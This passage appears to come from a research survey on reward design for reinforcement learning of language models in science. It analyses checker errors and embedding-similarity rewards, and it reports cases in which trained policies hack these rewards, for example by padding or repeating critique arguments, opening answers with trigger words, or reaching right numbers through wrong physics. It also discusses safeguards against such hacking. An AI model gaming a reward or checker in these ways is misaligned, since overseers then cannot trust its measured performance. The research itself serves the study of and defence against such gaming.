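With rates of 0.2 and 0.3, the gap $J$ is 0.5, half that of a perfect checker. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) analysed a simplified model of training in which learning slows as $J$ shrinks, stops when $J$ is zero and reverses when $J$ is negative. In their programming experiments, false positives did slightly more harm than false negatives at the same $J$. With $J = 0.3$, the trained model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 when the checker made no errors.

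Real errors usually follow a pattern that a policy can learn. The table uses results that Gupta and Joshi collected. Each row has its own set-up, so the two columns are best compared within a row.

| Checker's error | Accuracy with a sound checker | With the faulty checker |
|---|---|---|
| Flips the rewards on 40 percent of questions | 75.85 | 72.02 |
| Rejects some right answers because of their form | 54.46 | 51.82 |
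| Accepts wrong answers that open with "Certainly" | 85.6 | 64.3 |
| Accepts wrong answers that contain "python" | 85.6 | 0.6 |

The last two rows come from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), which found that neither the error rate nor $J$ predicts which of the three outcomes in its title will follow. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), for example, GRPO raised the share of responses that the checker accepted from 69.5 to 99.4 percent, while the correct share fell from 30.5 to 2.2 percent. If the checker accepted every correct response, as these figures suggest, it initially accepted about 56 percent of the wrong ones. That makes $J$ about 0.44, and for random errors of that size the theory predicts slower learning, not collapse.

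False positives don't always become more common during training, though. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared weak tests for computer programs with stricter ones. The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out problems differed by only 0.20 points. The share of reward going to wrongly accepted programs stayed flat in two model families and drifted down in the third.

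Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, offer an explanation for the disagreement. They trained a tiny transformer on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one wrong answer to each problem. Before training, wrong answers made up about 13 percent of what the checker would accept. When every problem had its own accepted wrong answer, this share fell to 2.5 percent. When all 64 problems had the same accepted wrong answer, it ended at 16 percent, with large differences between runs, and true accuracy was 84.0 percent instead of 97.4. At a higher learning rate, the share of the common wrong answer rose in all ten runs. This happens because all the problems update the same weights. Rejecting an answer on one problem makes it less likely on all of them, but an answer accepted on every problem is never made less likely in this way.

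The weaknesses of a similarity score are probably of this shared kind. Adopting the references' usual vocabulary, format and tone raises the score on almost every question, whether or not the science is right. This suggests that a habit of sounding like the reference would be hard to remove by training, but that is an inference, because nobody has run the multiplication experiment with a similarity reward.

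False negatives are less dramatic and, in science, much more common. Gupta and Joshi report that rule-based checkers recognize 86 to 93 percent of correct answers in mathematics but only 35 to 58 percent in general science. If a policy solves a question one time in ten, a group of eight rollouts has a 57 percent chance of containing both right and wrong answers. If the checker recognizes only 35 percent of the right answers, the chance that the group's rewards differ falls to 25 percent. *TinyV* (2025) found that this loss of signal hurts most early in training. In *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026), the choice of checker made little difference for simple numerical answers but a large difference for complex mathematical expressions.

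Policies can sometimes learn to avoid false negatives, where a checker rejects a correct answer. One policy learned to answer in Chinese because its checker rejected correct answers in English. Similarly, a policy whose correct derivations score poorly for similarity to the reference can adopt the reference's wording. This makes its derivations less varied but not necessarily less accurate.

A false positive that the policy can reproduce on demand is more dangerous than a false negative, which mainly slows learning and lowers the level the policy reaches. Replacing rules with a language-model checker trades some false negatives for false positives. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that model-based checkers were more accurate on fixed sets of answers but easier to hack during training. It recommends using rules wherever they work and, where a model is needed, using one trained to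 classify answers rather than one that writes out its judgement.

### What embeddings miss

An embedding reward can produce false positives because it reduces a whole text to one vector, in which a decisive word may have very little effect. Adeola (2026) tested this in *Focus On Facts* with 8,327 cases, each containing an original text, a near-copy with one fact changed, and a rewrite that keeps all the facts but uses different words. In one case, the near-copy changes the surface in a calculation about charged particles from magnesium to beryllium. An 80-million-parameter embedding model gave the false near-copies an average similarity of 0.992 to the original and the faithful rewrites 0.827. It scored the near-copy higher than the rewrite in 99.58 percent of cases.

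The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which makes the test harsher than one with equal lengths. But even in the quarter of cases with the least expansion, the false text scored 0.12 higher on average than the faithful rewrite. In a GRPO group of three faithful rewrites and one false near-copy, training would typically reinforce only the near-copy. Subtracting the similarity to an average explanation, as Pappone and colleagues do, would hardly help, since the near-copy is about as far from the average as the reference is.

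Negation causes the same problem. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) compared a headline saying that polar bear DNA may help fight obesity with a paraphrase and with its negation. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) made the same comparison using a long sentence about research grants, where the paraphrase changed "may be available" to "may very well be available".

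| Test | Similarity of the true rewording | Similarity of the false text |
|---|---|---|
| Adeola, one fact changed | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Cao, negation, nine models | 0.82 to 0.95 | 0.93 to 0.97 |
| *Text Corpora as Concept Fields*, negation | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Single-sentence examples can exaggerate the problem. On a larger dataset, Cao found that when people had rated two sentences as nearly or fully equivalent, embedding models placed the original sentence closer to its paraphrase than to its negation 77 percent of the time. A 23 percent error rate is still high for a training signal.

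Similarity scores can also miss reversed meaning in scientific text. In *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025), the negated reference answer was more similar to the reference than every other sentence compared except the model's own conclusion. *MedMeta* (2026) had six models draw medical conclusions from either genuine or negated evidence. Their average BERTScores ranged from 0.835 to 0.855 with genuine evidence and from 0.840 to 0.845 with negated evidence, and four of the six models scored slightly higher with negated evidence. According to *MindCopilot* (2026), BERTScore also stays high when a sentence swaps cause and effect. *Training for Compositional Sensitivity Reduces Dense Retrieval Generalization* (2026) reports that representing a sentence as a single vector can also miss the change in meaning when a modifier is attached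 to the wrong noun.

Embedding models do little better with quantities. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 models on lengths, masses, volumes and times. The models in effect had to choose which of two quantities was nearer to a third. They were right 68 percent of the time on average, and the best model 75 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent. The two models examined most closely both placed 2.5 metres nearer to 7.5 metres than to 3 metres, apparently because the strings look alike. Equal quantities in different units, such as 1 metre and 100 centimetres, should have a similarity of 1, but even the best-matched pair of units, seconds and milliseconds, reached only about 0.9. The same two models did roughly separate negative quantities from positive ones.

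*Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results for numbers inside sentences. Given a question such as who owns over 15 percent of a company, 13 embedding models ranked an answer with a suitable number above the same answer with an unsuitable one only 54 percent of the time. The paper's introduction illustrates the danger with an example from medicine, where blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110 differ by a few characters but call for very different treatment.

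These details often decide whether a scientific solution is right. Take the rule that a reaction at constant temperature and pressure can proceed spontaneously if its change in free energy is negative:

$$\Delta G = \Delta H - T\Delta S$$

The formula $\Delta G = \Delta H - T\Delta S$ gives −10 kJ/mol when $\Delta H$ is 50 kJ/mol and $T\Delta S$ is 60 kJ/mol, so the reaction can proceed. A solver who writes a plus sign instead of the minus gets 110 and concludes that it can't. The two solutions may share every definition and substitution, and nearly every sentence. One wrong word in a two-hundred-word essay is a small flaw, but an error in a derivation carries into the lines that depend on it.

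Training the encoder on such cases helps only partly. Adeola fine-tuned the embedding model to rank faithful rewrites above false near-copies, which raised its success rate from 0.4 to 29 percent. But the model also became worse at finding texts with the same content in a large collection, and it penalized omissions. If it were used in a reward, it would lower the score of a correct solution that skips a routine step.

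All these tests use texts that researchers constructed or selected. A policy that never sees the reference seldom writes a near-copy of it with one fact changed, though nobody has measured how often this happens in its rollouts. But the risk should grow during training, because the reward moves the policy's wording closer to the references.

### Policies that exploited a similarity score

*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) repeats a standard definition of when a reward is open to hacking. Let $\bar R(\pi)$ be the average measured reward of a policy and $\bar R^*(\pi)$ its average true reward. The measured reward is hackable if there are two policies under consideration for which

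$$\bar R(\pi) < \bar R(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad \bar R^*(\pi) > \bar R^*(\pi')$$

A similarity bonus can easily steer training toward a less accurate policy. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus half the answer's similarity to the reference on a scale from 0 to 1. A policy with 40 percent accuracy and an average similarity of 0.5 gets an average reward of 0.65, while one with 35 percent accuracy and an average similarity of 0.7 gets 0.70.

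The clearest documented case is in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026). Wang, Wang and colleagues trained models to critique two responses to a prompt and pick the better one. With only two options, a correct pick is weak evidence of a sound critique. About 26 percent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct picks, for example, came with a flawed critique. The team therefore also rewarded similarity to a critique written by a person. A language model extracted the arguments from the model's critique and the human one, then matched them.

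The team began with recall, the share of the person's arguments that the model's critique contains. On 49 labelled critiques, recall had distinguished sound critiques from unsound ones with 94 percent accuracy, the best of all the measures. But in training, the policy learned to write too many criticisms, which raised the reward and lowered performance on benchmarks. If a person makes four points, a list of forty criticisms that happens to include all four has a recall of 1, while a careful critique that includes three of them has a recall of 0.75.

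F1 also includes precision, the share of the model's own arguments that match. The list of forty has a precision of 0.1 and an F1 score of 0.18, so padding no longer raises the reward. Wang and colleagues switched to F1, but with longer training the policy learned to exploit the reward in another way, by repeating identical criticisms. Its outputs became very long, and the similarity reward rose while the reward for picking the right response fell.

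The paper doesn't explain why repetition increased the reward, but each copy of a matching argument may have counted towards precision. Suppose a critique makes four arguments, two of which match two of the person's four. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the model adds ten more copies of one matching argument and each copy counts, precision rises to 12/14 and F1 to 0.63. The reward in this study required an F1 score above 0.5, so repetition alone would be enough for this critique to receive it.

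So the measure that did best on a fixed set of critiques was the first to fail in training. Most designers of similarity rewards report agreement with human labels on fixed outputs, but that agreement is a poor guide to what a policy will do once it is trained to maximize the measure.

The direct evidence is thinner for mathematics and science. MATH accuracy dropped slightly when SPEAR ran without its answer reward, which is consistent with a policy that learned to resemble solutions without solving more problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a clearer test for process reward models, which grade individual steps. After GRPO training against one of these models, 43 percent of the gain in reward disappeared when researchers rephrased the policy's responses. The same test would work for any similarity reward whose designers claim that it measures content. Policies have also earned rewards from language-model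 judges with text that had no content.

### The right number from the wrong physics

Checking only the final answer would prevent a policy from earning reward by imitating the reference, but it allows a different kind of false positive. In *Solving Physics Olympiad via Reinforcement Learning on Physics Simulators*, Prabhudesai, Satpathy and colleagues (2026) generate mechanics problems by assembling random scenes from objects such as blocks, pulleys and springs. A simulator computes the answer, and a rollout earns the reward if its number is within 5 percent of the simulator's.

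Some of these problems have shortcut solutions. In one example, a block and a wedge move relative to each other, and a correct solution must treat their motions together. A weaker model may treat them as one rigid body and still get the right number. Because of the 5 percent tolerance, a wrong solution can also earn full reward. If a force of 20 N pulls two joined blocks of 10 kg and 0.4 kg, the acceleration is 1.92 m/s². A solver that forgets the small block gets 2.00 m/s², which is 4 percent too high but within the tolerance.

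The team checks for shortcuts by removing one component of the scene at a time, or replacing a joint with a rigid connection, and rerunning the simulation. If a question's answer stays the same, a solver could have ignored that part of the physics, so the team discards the question. This removes about 15 percent of the questions.

A 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on mechanics problems from the International Physics Olympiad was 5.68 percent before training, 7.14 percent after training on unfiltered questions and 13.15 percent after training on a set with shortcut questions removed. The test has only 77 problems, so the gap between the two trained models is under five problems. Filtering also changes the mix of training data, and the discarded questions may have been too easy to teach the model much. Still, the result fits the idea that rewarding correct answers reached through wrong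 physics does lasting damage.

The filter works because a simulator can compute what would have happened in a slightly different scene. Most textbook questions have no simulator, so a reference solution is one of the few available checks on the physical model, if the reward can detect the relevant step. A rubric criterion requiring the block and the wedge to move separately would detect the shortcut, but a whole-text embedding might not, since both solutions discuss the same block, wedge and forces.

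### How well do the safeguards work?

The most common safeguard is to give similarity a weight below 1. If a right answer earns 1 and similarity adds at most 0.5, every right rollout outscores every wrong one. But a less accurate policy can still get a higher average reward, as with the policies at 40 and 35 percent accuracy. The lower weight also doesn't help in a group with no right answer, where the wrong answer most similar to the reference gets the largest advantage. At a success rate of one in a hundred, 92 percent of groups of eight have no right answer, so the policy trains mostly on imitation, whatever the weight.

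A correctness gate withholds the bonus from wrong answers, as in GAR. Wang and colleagues also use one, reasoning that a wrong pick almost always comes with a bad critique. A gate also makes it harder to trade accuracy for similarity. In the example, the policy with 40 percent accuracy would earn 0.40 × 1.25 = 0.50 and the one with 35 percent accuracy would earn 0.35 × 1.35 = 0.47, so the more accurate policy now ranks higher. The less accurate policy would overtake it again only if its average similarity rose above about 0.86.

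With a gate, the 92 percent of groups that contain only failures provide no feedback. The anchored reward then only distinguishes among correct solutions, so the model cannot learn from near misses.

A compromise is to use the graded score only when every rollout in a group fails, and the outcome reward alone otherwise. Gupta and Joshi report that this avoided reward hacking when the graded score came from a process reward model, whereas using the same kind of model as the whole reward had led to collapse. The mechanism Li, Pandey and Chen describe may be part of the reason. When some rollouts in a group are correct, the outcome reward penalizes wrong solutions in the reference's style. But if the training set is so hard that nearly all groups fail, the graded score determines nearly every update and this protection is weak.

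#### Why a bonus at the end isn't potential-based shaping

There is a well-known way to add guidance to a reward without changing which policy is best. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that it is safe to add a bonus of the following form to each step:

$$F(x, x') = \gamma\,\Phi(x') - \Phi(x)$$

Here $x$ is the state before the step, $x'$ is the state after it, $\gamma$ is the discount on future rewards, and the potential $\Phi$ is any function that scores states. For a language model, the state is the question plus the text so far, and $\Phi$ could be the similarity of that text to the reference. With no discounting, the bonuses over a rollout of $T$ steps cancel in pairs:

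$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(x_{t+1}) - \Phi(x_t)\big] = \Phi(x_T) - \Phi(x_0)$$

The theorem requires the potential to be zero once the rollout has ended. The bonuses then sum to $-\Phi(x_0)$, which depends only on the question. Suppose the potential is 0 at the start, 0.4 after the first step, 0.7 after the second and 0 at the end. The bonuses are 0.4, 0.3 and −0.7, which sum to zero. The policy is rewarded early for following the reference, but the final bonus cancels that reward, so imitation can't compensate for a wrong answer.

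A similarity bonus added at the end of a rollout is never subtracted later, so two rollouts on the same question can keep different bonuses, such as 0.7 and 0.2. For this reason, the bonus usually falls outside the guarantee. This alone doesn't prove that the bonus does harm. If a policy could solve every problem and the bonus had a weight below 1, the best policy would still always be right, but it would prefer the correct solutions that most resemble the reference.

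A bonus that does satisfy the theorem has no effect in ordinary GRPO. As Yang and colleagues explain, common single-turn training treats the whole rollout, reasoning and answer together, as a single action. The only bonus the theorem then allows is $-\Phi(x_0)$, which is the same for every rollout in the group, so it cancels when GRPO subtracts the group mean. Shaping can make a difference only if training assigns credit to steps separately.

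The version of ExpRL that grades each section comes close, since its credits always add up to zero. But it credits each section only with that section's own change in score, while the theorem concerns all the reward that follows a step, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

#### Closing loopholes and watching for new ones

F1 is a better default than recall because it penalizes padding, but it needs a repetition check as well. Wang and colleagues instructed the model that compares critiques to check first whether the policy repeats its arguments. SPEAR's rule of counting each distinct step once serves the same purpose and takes little compute. Neither method catches all repetition, since a policy could make one point several times in different words.

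Which loopholes are closed first matters more than how many are closed. In the multiplication experiments of Li, Pandey and Chen, two repairs to the checker that removed the same number of errors led to accuracies up to 38 points apart. The useful repairs stopped the checker from accepting wrong answers that the model already tended to give on many problems. To apply this to a similarity reward, one would read high-scoring wrong rollouts from many questions and look for what they have in common.

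Scoring each rollout against the closest of several references would reduce false negatives and loosen the constraint on methods. But adding references can raise a rollout's highest score and never lower it, whether the rollout is right or wrong. If a wrong rollout has a 5 percent chance of passing as similar to any one reference, and the chances are independent, it has a 19 percent chance of passing as similar to at least one of four. Extra references are therefore safer with a correctness gate than without one.

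Even with these measures, researchers still need to compare the reward with the truth during training. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a trusted measure of correctness beside the training reward, and measuring false positives and false negatives on the policy's own outputs both early and late in training. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, the checker accepted 99.4 percent of responses at the end, so the training reward alone would have suggested success. A held-out set of questions with reliable answers would have revealed the collapse. In one of the studies that Gupta and Joshi review, reward and true accuracy diverged only around step 450, so a single check early in the run would have missed it.

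For science, the held-out questions should be open-ended, because a policy can gain on multiple choice through luck or format. An expert should also read a sample of the correct solutions, since held-out accuracy can't distinguish a policy that understands the block and the wedge from one that gets the right answer by treating them as glued together. Trusted checks can also be used during training, but Gupta and Joshi's figures suggest that occasional use isn't enough against a strong loophole. When a perfect checker replaced the faulty one every tenth step, runs that would have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse took a perfect check every second step, and even then the policy kept producing the text that triggered the faulty checker's error.
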